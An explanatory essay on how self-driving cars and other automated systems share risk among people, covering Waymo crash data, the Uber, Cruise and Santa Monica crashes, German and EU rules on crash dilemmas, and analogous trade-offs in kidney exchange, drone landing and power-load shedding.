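Bonnefon's hypothetical companies prevented the same number of deaths, but one left pedestrians with nearly all the remaining risk. Waymo's injury crashes do not follow that pattern. The totals in the table's last row are estimates from Waymo's published percentages, and the table omits some smaller categories.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
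|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| **All injury crashes** | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 20% of the benchmark's injury crashes but 13% of Waymo's. These totals give no sign that passengers have become safer at the expense of people outside the car. They also don't show that Waymo's planner gives special weight to the safety of those people, since even the selfish planner in the Munich simulations reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

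Rear-end crashes improved least and now make up nearly half of the injury crashes. Usually another driver runs into the robotaxi. Among the more serious rear-end crashes in Jang's data, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, though chance could explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that following drivers have gained less than others, with no evidence that they are worse off, for example because driverless cars brake abruptly.

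In some robotaxi collisions, another driver hits a person first, and the impact throws the person or their bicycle into the robotaxi. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports such a death in Dallas. In Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn seriously injured a cyclist and threw the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, according to the crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A better cost function in the Waymo could hardly have protected that cyclist.

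Broad categories can also hide a rise in risk for a small group, and children boarding school buses may be one such group. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is examining a case from Austin on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, as Texas law requires. The car then prompted a remote agent to confirm whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

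Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to correct their software, which may have helped but did not solve the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

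Koopman estimates in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, while Waymo says they are better. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the school bus incidents would not appear in the injury totals even if Koopman is right.

The Austin case also supports a complaint by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, that safety claims need to include information about the people who assist the cars remotely. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. But the remote staff can still be a bottleneck. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how, when a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, the cars sent requests for help faster than staff could respond.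 Some cars stopped in the road, though nobody was hurt.

### Three crashes and the decisions behind them

Individual crashes show which design choices contributed to harm, a detail missing from injury totals. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes, one involving an Uber test car in 2018 and the other a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes.

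An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, a rule delayed hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

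The delay involved a moral choice, even though no part of this program compared Herzberg's life with anything else. Uber accepted later braking in real emergencies in return for fewer unnecessary stops. Whether that was reasonable depended on how reliably someone else would brake, and Uber had left that job to one person who had to watch an uneventful road for hours.

A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and then moved about 20 feet to the kerb with her underneath. Cruise said in its recall filing that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump because a stopped car endangers the vehicles behind it, but a car that has hit a pedestrian and cannot detect where she is should stay still, even if it blocks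 the road. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty and was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) past a queue of vehicles at school drop-off time. The girl got out of one of them and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

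According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), one of its cars braked to under 6 mph before it hit a child. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Waymo used a computer model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company calls the difference a safety benefit. Koopman objects that the model covers only what happens once the child is visible, and that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier because children often run into the road at drop-off time.

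A rough calculation supports Koopman. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, just under 16², so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from nearly 16 mph. The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. If the car had still been doing 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped in time.

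Waymo may be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, but the more important decision was how fast to pass the queue. NHTSA is investigating that decision in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which it opened to find out whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby.

### Dilemmas in crash records and company reports

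None of these three crashes forced the car to choose whom to hit. Uber's car could have braked earlier, Cruise's could have stayed still, and Waymo's could have approached more slowly. Liu estimates that about 95% of accidents and disengagements (when the automation hands over control or a person takes it) happen in situations that are routine for human drivers.

Deployed cars may still face dilemmas, but federal crash reports are a poor way to find out whether they do. A report contains the company's description of the crash and details such as injuries, damage and the vehicles' movements, but not the trajectories the planner rejected. If a car swerved away from one person and hit another, a reader might not be able to tell that it had a choice. The descriptions can also obscure simpler facts, such as who struck whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless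 car had struck the other party, but the language model Jang used to read the companies' descriptions identified this in only 7.

Companies have also published little about dilemmas. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) examined 86 business and technical reports from 29 companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California. The researchers read the reports, then checked their findings with a program that searched for words linked to 21 ethical issues. More than half of the 238 academic articles they reviewed mentioned the trolley problem, but none of the company reports described such a dilemma. None addressed fairness or discrimination either.

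The companies accepted that crashes would happen. They discussed rare "edge cases", mostly as problems to solve with testing and better sensors. Martinho and colleagues conclude that companies seem to prefer designs with the lowest risk of liability, which rely on traffic rules and collision avoidance.

Nuro, which builds small delivery vehicles that carry no passengers, came closest to stating a priority. It said in its report that in an unavoidable collision, the vehicle could put people and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. This is an easier commitment for Nuro than for a robotaxi company, which would have to say how it ranks a passenger against a cyclist.

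Intel, which owned Mobileye, committed to a more demanding standard for ordinary driving in a report. Where a parked car might hide a pedestrian, a vehicle should travel slowly enough to avoid an accident even if a child runs out. Waymo had not adopted this standard, and its car in Santa Monica did not meet it.

These documents were written for investors, customers and regulators, and the newest are from 2020. They show what companies chose to publish, which may differ from what their software does. Waymo now publishes far more about its results. It also says it approves new software only after finding an "absence of unreasonable risk". That standard applies to the driving system as a whole, so it does not specify how much extra danger the car may impose on a cyclist to save its passenger a minute.

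## Laws and official ethics codes

Companies decide how their cars distribute risk, but a few governments have set limits on those decisions. Germany acted first. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop. The ministry, then abbreviated BMVI, published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The German parliament turned some of the rules into law in 2021, and the European Union adopted similar wording in 2022.

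### The German commission on dilemmas

The commission wanted cars to avoid dilemmas through defensive driving, better brakes and restrictions on where they operate. If danger is unavoidable, its seventh rule requires a car to accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. The members knew this could go wrong, for example if a car hit a road tanker and caused an oil spill. They kept the rule because cars could not yet calculate such consequences.

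Germany's ethics commission on automated driving did not think anyone could standardise a choice between one human life and another. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide afterwards that the driver was not to blame. The commission argued that programmers cannot easily turn such a judgement into a general instruction in advance.

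The ninth rule has four parts:

- A car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts seem to conflict, since a program that reduces injuries has to compare numbers of victims. The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 ruling on a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member explains that the people in the airliner are identifiable, but when a programmer writes a general rule, nobody knows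 who the victims will be. The commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be.

The comparison works only if the rule reduces every road user's risk equally, as the commission itself requires. Suppose that 100 times a year a car must hit either a lone walker or a group of three, and that the walker is in its path half the time and the group the other half. If cars always stay on course, 50 lone walkers and 150 people in groups die. If they always spare the group, 100 lone walkers die and nobody in a group does. Total deaths fall by half, but twice as many lone walkers die. The rule benefits everyone equally only if everyone spends the same share of their time on the road alone, and cyclists, for example, mostly ride alone.

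The commission did not conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, so a car could not swerve onto the pavement and kill one person to save five. It left open a narrower case, in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many the car can save. Choosing the fewest deaths seemed reasonable there, but the members could not agree and asked for more research. In Gogoll and Müller's example, where everyone in both cars is already in danger, the car might therefore be allowed to save the larger number.

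The protection of uninvolved people is also unclear, because the commission never defines them. A pedestrian on the pavement presumably qualifies, but a cyclist in the next lane may not. The commission also holds that nobody may oblige a car's user to die for others. In its example, a car on a hillside road must either drive over a cliff or head towards children playing on the road. If the children count as uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice them, but its user has no duty to die for them.

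### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

Section 1e lists the equipment that a driverless vehicle must have in Germany. Its wording on dilemmas comes from the government's bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that

- aims to prevent and reduce damage;
- considers the importance of what is at stake when it cannot avoid harming one thing or another, with human life as the highest priority; and
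- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

This rules out Evans and colleagues' example ranking, which puts young people first. It also requires a car to hit a parked van rather than a person.

Section 1e does not forbid a car from hitting one person instead of five, because the number of people at risk is not a personal characteristic. It does not require that choice either. The explanatory notes repeat the commission's list of personal features but omit its ban on offsetting victims against one another. They add that any rule on dilemmas must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life, so a court might still apply the ban. The government chose general wording because it thought any list of specific dilemmas would have gaps.

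The section also does not settle whether a car should favour passengers or pedestrians. Being inside the car is not obviously a personal characteristic, so a planner that always favoured passengers might comply. A different provision of the bill does mention uninvolved people. It requires the car to check any manoeuvre its remote supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger uninvolved people or other road users. Such a check might have helped in Austin, where a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus, but only if the car had recognised the danger itself.

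When a car overtakes a cyclist, an ordinary traffic rule matters more than the provisions above. German drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, and a driverless car must do the same. The minimum gap doesn't depend on comparing one person's life with another's.

### The EU expert group

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a group of 14 experts appointed by the European Commission moved the discussion from dilemmas to everyday risk. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, chaired the group.

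The first recommendation is that no category of road user should be at greater risk from automated cars than from conventional driving. This applies separately to each new model and software update, so a good average across a company's fleet is not enough. But the recommendation still allows some groups to benefit much more than others. In Bonnefon's earlier example of two companies, the company whose cars killed 180 pedestrians and 20 passengers a year would pass if human drivers had killed more people in each group.

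The fifth recommendation addresses that inequality by having researchers compare each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists accounted for 5% of the hours and 15% of the serious injuries, their ratio would be 3, and regulators could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room. The recommendation allows this to leave other people with less room, as long as the total harm to them stays below its present level. So when automation makes driving safer for everyone, cyclists can get a larger share of the improvement.

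The ratio depends on how researchers measure exposure. If cyclists averaged 15 km/h and everyone else 45 km/h, cyclists in this example would cover less than 2% of the distance, and their ratio would rise to nearly 9. The group uses hours as an example but leaves the choice open.

The sixth recommendation treats a dilemma as an extreme case of sharing risk. By default, a car's behaviour in a crash is acceptable if the car followed the group's principles throughout the events leading to it, and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that it may be hard to identify exactly when managing risk turns into a dilemma.

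This makes a car's approach speed part of the judgement. But whom the car hits still depends on its ordinary weights, which the group does not specify.

### What the EU regulation requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles for sale in the EU. Like section 1e, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also contains two requirements that section 1e lacks: a car may not treat the lives of people outside it as less important than those of people inside, and its strategy for avoiding or reducing collisions should account for how vulnerable the road users are.

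The rule about people outside the car forbids a car that puts its passengers first, such as one with the ethical knob turned towards egoism, but allows one that always puts pedestrians first. A car that gave everyone equal weight would also comply, but it might kill its passenger to save two pedestrians, and the German commission rejected any duty to make that sacrifice.

The ban on using personal characteristics is hard to apply. The expert group suggests that cars may need to be more cautious around young children, who are less predictable. That seems sensible when a car approaches a school, but a planner that always uses the same cost function would also give children this preference in an emergency, where the regulation forbids it. Engineers could base the extra caution on unpredictability alone and remove it once a collision is unavoidable, but the planner would then have to detect when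 that happens, which the group considers difficult.

The regulation is more exact about tests. If another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

t = v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the car's strongest braking, ρ is the delay before it brakes and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, these are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. With a speed difference of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds.

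A car must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, if the car is travelling at 60 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The Waymo car in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h, so it would have narrowly failed. The rule counts only the speed lost before impact. A car that brakes from 50 to 30 km/h therefore passes, while one that approaches cautiously at 25 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 6 km/h fails. A separate requirement to anticipate hidden pedestrians should discourage the faster approach, but it sets no numerical threshold.

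Manufacturers set their own targets for overall safety. The regulation's suggested target is one death per ten million hours of driving, a tenth of the rate Mobileye estimates for human drivers. A company would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this with 95% confidence from road driving alone. That would take a fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, five and a half years. Manufacturers therefore must rely heavily on simulation and other indirect evidence. The target also doesn't specify how the remaining deaths may be divided between passengers and pedestrians.

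The figure of 1,500 is also the legal limit on how many vehicles of one type can enter service each year under the EU's small-series scheme. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves, but leaves the provisions on dilemmas unchanged. The need for local permission can also slow companies down. The German digital industry association Bitkom asks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies no longer need a new approval to add neighbouring streets to an approved area.

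### Britain, the United Nations, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no rule on dilemmas. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and ministers must publish safety principles for judging whether it can. Ministers must design these principles to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The principles could include a rule on how risk is shared, but the Act does not require one.

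The United Nations already has a regulation on automated lane keeping. In January 2026 one of its working parties approved a draft regulation covering automated driving systems more generally, and the parent body was due to vote on it that June. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to present a structured argument that its system is safe, and authorities audit the company, test the vehicle and monitor its record. This approach suits software that changes often, but it lets the manufacturer make most decisions about who bears the risk.

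The United States has no federal rule on how a driverless car should choose between people. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. States decide whether and where the cars may operate. American regulators therefore act mostly after something has gone wrong, as they did with the school buses.

China relies on national pilot schemes and city regulations. Shenzhen's rules, in force since 2022, make the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle liable when it is at fault. Beijing's rules followed in April 2025. These rules mainly concern permission, supervision and liability. The science ministry's ethics guidelines of July 2025 are advisory.

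### Majority opinion and the law

The table compares the German and EU documents with the survey results.

| | Age | Number of lives | People inside and outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission | Must not count | No offsetting, but general harm reduction may be justifiable | No duty to sacrifice the user; uninvolved people protected |
| Section 1e | Must not count | Undecided | Undecided |
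| EU expert group | Extra caution around children possible | Depends on how the car shares risk | More protection for vulnerable groups |
| EU regulation | Must not count | Undecided | People outside may not rank lower |
| Survey majorities | Depends on the question | Save more | Pedestrians slightly favoured |

Legislators have been firmest about age, even though public opinion is least stable on that question. A ban on age discrimination fits existing principles of equal treatment, and ignoring age makes little difference if a car cannot estimate it reliably. Legislators have avoided the question of whether a car should save the greater number of people, although public opinion on it is fairly consistent. In Germany, a rule on this would force them to take a position on the airliner ruling.

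But leaving the question open would give passengers and pedestrians no way to tell which choice a car would make. Two manufacturers could both comply with section 1e while one's car swerves to save the larger group and the other's brakes in its lane.

### Testing for careful and competent driving

A rule that requires self-driving cars to match human drivers needs to specify which human drivers. An average crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat the average without driving as well as a careful person. British courts already use the competent and careful driver as the standard for careless driving, but they apply it to one incident at a time, based on the facts of that incident.

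One solution is to define a reference driver mathematically. The driver in the UN's lane-keeping regulation starts to brake 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. Replacing the 0.1 seconds in the EU formula with that delay raises the limit at a speed difference of 60 km/h from 1.64 to 2.29 seconds. The EU therefore requires a car to prevent some crashes that this driver could not prevent.

Such a model tests reactions but not the judgement that comes before them. Koopman objected to Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica for the same reason. A fuller test would also measure how fast a car passes a school queue, how much room it leaves a cyclist and how often it forces others to brake. The EU regulation already requires a car turning into a stream of traffic to leave enough time that drivers with right of way never have to brake harder than 3 m/s². Examiners could set similar limits for other manoeuvres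 by recording skilled drivers on the same streets, though they would still have to decide which drivers were careful enough.

### When a car may break a traffic rule

A careful driver sometimes breaks the law, for instance by mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through. The expert group accepts that this can be right, since traffic rules exist for safety. It proposes three responses. Legislators can change the rule, the car can hand the decision to a human, or the car can break the rule if it can produce an explanation that a court can review. Comfort and efficiency do not justify breaking a rule.

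Germany mostly uses the second option. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to its remote supervisor, who may approve it. At Lin's fallen branch, the car would stop and propose crossing the double line. A car behind a slow cyclist could not propose this, because it can continue legally at the cyclist's speed.

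Requiring approval works for a branch, but not for a child who runs out, because there is no time to get it. It also fails if too many cars request approval at once, as they did in San Francisco's power cut. Britain's Act is more flexible. It treats a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so an occasional breach does not disqualify it.

Nick Reed, a member of the expert group, developed its recommendation with colleagues in *Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2021). They examine speeding and mounting the pavement, and argue that existing traffic rules do not suit automated cars because the rules depend on human interpretation. In their view, a separate set of rules for these cars would not solve the problem either. They propose that governments define "ethical goal functions", with advice from citizens, and that manufacturers design cars to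 score well on them. A car could then break a rule when doing so improved its score, and regions could choose different functions.

The proposal would let voters influence the trade-offs. But a published function would need to include the technical settings as well as the weights, since a single exponent in the Munich planner could change how much room a cyclist got. The proposal could also allow more rule-breaking than people expect. If a small reduction in total risk justified driving on the pavement, pedestrians would lose a protection that is valuable partly because it does not depend on anyone's calculation. A safer version would let a car break a rule only to prevent a likely injury, and never if that put someone who had been safe in serious danger.

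### Whether anyone checks the weights

None of these laws sets a planner's weights or specifically requires an official to inspect them. In Germany, the manufacturer makes a binding declaration that its vehicle meets section 1e, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle if it also meets the technical requirements. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must document the system's design, and the authority verifies the safety argument with spot checks and tests. An inspector could ask about the weights during this process but would have no standard to judge them against.

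The data that cars must store would not show the weights either. The German bill lists 13 kinds of data, including speed, position, acceleration and the software version, and requires owners to keep them after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. European Commission rules require a record of events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions and, where appropriate, the reasons for them. Neither list includes the trajectories that the planner rejected, and the American crash reports don't include them either.

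The expert group recommended auditing the algorithms, and the German commission wanted an independent agency to learn from accidents. An auditor could run every manufacturer's software through the same simulated scenes, such as one with a cyclist ahead and a lorry approaching, and change one detail at a time. The auditor might not need to read the code, which would reveal little about a learned planner. If the car left the cyclist less room when it carried a passenger than when it was empty, the auditor would have evidence of how the software weighs the passenger's safety against the cyclist's, and could ask the manufacturer to justify the difference.

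## What carries over to other automated systems

Writers on machine ethics often present the self-driving car as a precedent for other machines. Charisi and colleagues describe driverless cars as "only the forefront of a whole generation of intelligent systems". They point out that people have used partly autonomous machines, such as factory robots and automated trains, for fifty years. Those machines either operated in a separate space or could not damage their surroundings, whereas cars share space with others and can cause damage. Most of the research on moral machines that Goodall reviewed in 2014 concerned weapons or machine intelligence in general, so the car brought the subject into everyday life.

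Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, write that self-driving cars could stand in for any domain where autonomous systems interact with people. In Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics*, Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse say that the issues around these cars illustrate many of the ethical questions AI raises. Neither claim is mainly about crashes. Dubljevic and colleagues had a panel of 19 experts compare ways of introducing the cars on 8 benefits and 13 harms, including lost jobs and less walkable cities, and regulated fleets owned by companies came out best.

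The self-driving car sets a precedent for machine ethics because of five features. Designers fix its choices before anyone knows who will be affected, and they cannot be sure of the outcomes. Many of the people at risk never agreed to the risk. Thousands of cars follow the same rule, and what happens to one car depends on what others do. Kidney exchanges, drones and power networks each share some of these features.

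### Who gets a kidney

Kidney exchanges help patients who have a willing donor whose kidney does not suit them. If Ann's donor suits Ben and Ben's donor suits Ann, they can swap. Loops can be longer, but most exchanges limit them to between two and four pairs. All the operations in a loop have to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

Software chooses the kidney exchange loops in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) compares this with driving. A car needs software to decide because a person would be too slow, while an exchange needs it because there are too many possible combinations for a person to search. Doctors therefore have time to review a match before anyone operates, and many matches fail at that stage.

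The basic algorithm looks for the largest number of transplants. Several solutions may tie for the largest number, and then priority weights can decide who gets a kidney. Committees usually set these weights, often without explaining them. Freedman and colleagues tried asking the public instead. They had 100 people list what should and should not count, and the most popular answers were age, health habits and general health. (The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably helped it.) Another 289 people then chose between pairs of fictional patients. From their answers, the researchers gave each of eight types of patient a score p, such that

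P(patient i chosen over patient j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The table shows five of the eight, along with evenly spaced scores that the researchers tried for comparison. Cancer means skin cancer in remission, and heavy drinking means five drinks a day before being diagnosed with kidney disease.

| Patient | Score from the public | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
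| Aged 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| Aged 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| Aged 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| Aged 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

A score of 0.236 means that people would choose the first patient over the second about 81% of the time, not that they value the first patient's life four times as much.

The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach that number, it picks the one with the highest total score, so the priorities never reduce the number of matches in a given round. The two sets of scores can still lead to different choices. Suppose one solution treats the patients in the first and last rows, and another treats two patients like the one in the second row. The first solution wins under the public's scores, by 1.003 to 0.472, and the second wins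 under the evenly spaced ones, by 1.998 to 1.993. But in simulations of five years of matching, the two sets gave almost the same results. The order of the patients mattered, but the exact weights hardly did, probably because the software used the weights only to break ties. In the Munich planner, by contrast, changing a single exponent could change how much room a cyclist got.

The priorities changed who received a kidney. The software matched about 62% of pairs with or without them, but with them it matched patients in the first row nearly twice as often as those in the last. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types already made them hard to match. As with the two car companies in Bonnefon's example, no one could have told from the overall total who had lost out.

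It is easier to agree on a rule for a transplant exchange than for driverless cars, and Foot's distinction between duties to help and duties not to injure explains why. An exchange distributes help among people who are already ill, and the harm is missing a transplant, so few object to helping as many as possible. A car that swerves to save more people may kill somebody who was safe. Pedestrians also never signed up to share a road with driverless cars, unlike patients, who apply to join an exchange.

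The acceptable criteria also differ between systems. German and European rules forbid cars from using age in a dilemma, but American kidney allocation already uses it to some extent. Participants also ranked the older heavy drinker below the older patient with cancer. This ranking resembles the responsibility principle and has the same weakness, because a record of someone's drinking does not show how much choice they had.

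In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) use kidney exchange to show how a reasonable rule can have unfair effects. Giving priority to healthier patients could put poorer people at a disadvantage, because they are likely to have more illnesses besides kidney failure. Awad and colleagues propose that researchers write a moral principle as an algorithm, run it on many cases and compare the results with people's considered judgements. When the two conflict, researchers revise either the principle or the judgement and try again. Keeling's counterexample to Leben's algorithm worked in much the same way.

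### Where a failing drone comes down

A drone that develops a fault over a city may have to land within seconds. Unlike a car, it has no passengers to protect, so its designers do not face the conflict between buyers and bystanders that Bonnefon and colleagues found. The people below may get no benefit from the flight, and nobody has asked them to accept the risk. The harm depends mainly on how many people are underneath and how hard the drone hits them.

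Aviation authorities have ranked these risks more explicitly than road authorities have. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes a widely used set of guidelines, SORA, which gives each operation a ground-risk class. For drones less than a metre across, flying over a controlled area within the pilot's sight is class 1, and flying over a gathering of people is class 7, or 8 if the pilot cannot see the drone. Operators can lower the class by exposing fewer people, softening the impact or having an emergency plan, which may include automatic landing. But these classes rank whole flights, so they do not determine, for example, whether a 1% chance of hitting a crowd during a landing is worse than a 20% chance of hitting one person.

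A drone that chooses an emergency landing site by counting the people below can also choose badly. According to *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), a drone that comes down on a busy road can always cause an accident with several deaths, even under a parachute. Because a parachute does reduce the danger to a person the drone lands on, a drone with a good parachute might do better to land in a park with a few walkers than on a busy road with no pedestrians.

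Some priorities about whom to protect are built into technical settings. The drone in *Vision-based Safe Autonomous UAV Docking with Panoramic Sensors* (2023) looks for a landing point as far as possible from everyone it detects. A parameter, α, controls how much extra weight it gives to the people closest to it. A high value protects the nearest person but could bring the drone closer to somebody else, so setting α distributes risk among people, even though it looks like an ordinary engineering choice.

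Newer designs put some of the priorities in written instructions. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) gives an AI model photographs of possible landing surfaces and a prompt listing the safety factors it must consider. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) adds context. In one test, the model is told that it is nine o'clock on a Thursday morning and that there is a football match nearby, then judges whether sites such as a metro depot, a scenic area and farmland are suitable. The context helps it avoid crowds and temporary structures that ordinary sensors miss. However, the model runs on remote servers, and the resulting delay matters for a falling drone, as it did for the language models that steered a Toyota.

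In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben applies the same maximin-based method to self-driving cars and search-and-rescue drones, so Keeling's objection would apply to both. A rescue drone that always tried to improve the lowest chance of survival could use up its battery on someone almost beyond help while others died.

### Whose power to cut

When a storm damages a power network or demand exceeds supply, the operator has to disconnect some customers, a step called load shedding. Operators usually try to minimise the total power they cut, sometimes giving extra weight to important customers. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, point out that this can put most of the burden on a few customers. They compare several alternatives, including a Rawlsian rule that minimises the largest cut to any one customer.

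Suppose an operator can choose between two plans for three towns. The figures are made up.

| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| Plan 2 | 25 MW | 25 MW | 25 MW | 75 MW |

An operator who minimises the total chooses plan 1, while one who minimises the largest cut chooses plan 2. Sundar and colleagues define the price of fairness as the relative increase in the total, which is 25% here. The operator can also compromise between these two rules by raising each cut to a power p before adding them up. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary total, and a higher p counts large cuts more heavily. The choice switches from plan 1 to plan 2 when p passes about 1.25, so an obscure exponent again determines who bears the harm.

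Sundar and colleagues prefer another method, which minimises the total cut but requires a minimum level of equality between customers. This can cause the levelling-down problem that affects the Munich planner. For example, a damaged line might leave one town 40 MW short while its neighbour has all the power it needs but cannot send any across. Any equality requirement above zero would force the operator to cut the neighbour's power too, by the full 40 MW if equality must be complete, without helping the first town. Minimising the sum of the cuts, each raised to a power, avoids this because an unnecessary cut always makes the sum larger.

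Sundar and colleagues prove that requiring power cuts to be shared more equally cannot reduce their total. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) found that spreading cuts more evenly may raise the total slightly. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026), an equity-based method for organising repairs left about 2% of demand unserved, compared with about 12% for a method based on distance. This is consistent with the proof because the distance-based method was not the best possible one, so a fairer plan could also be more efficient.

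Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the harm. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) lists many measures of fairness, which designers can apply to benefits, discomfort or prices. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) weights each area's lost service by its social vulnerability. One of its measures gives a perfect score when the weighted losses are equal everywhere, so an area twice as vulnerable should lose half as much service. A long blackout shared in those proportions would also get a perfect score, so the measure should be used with others.

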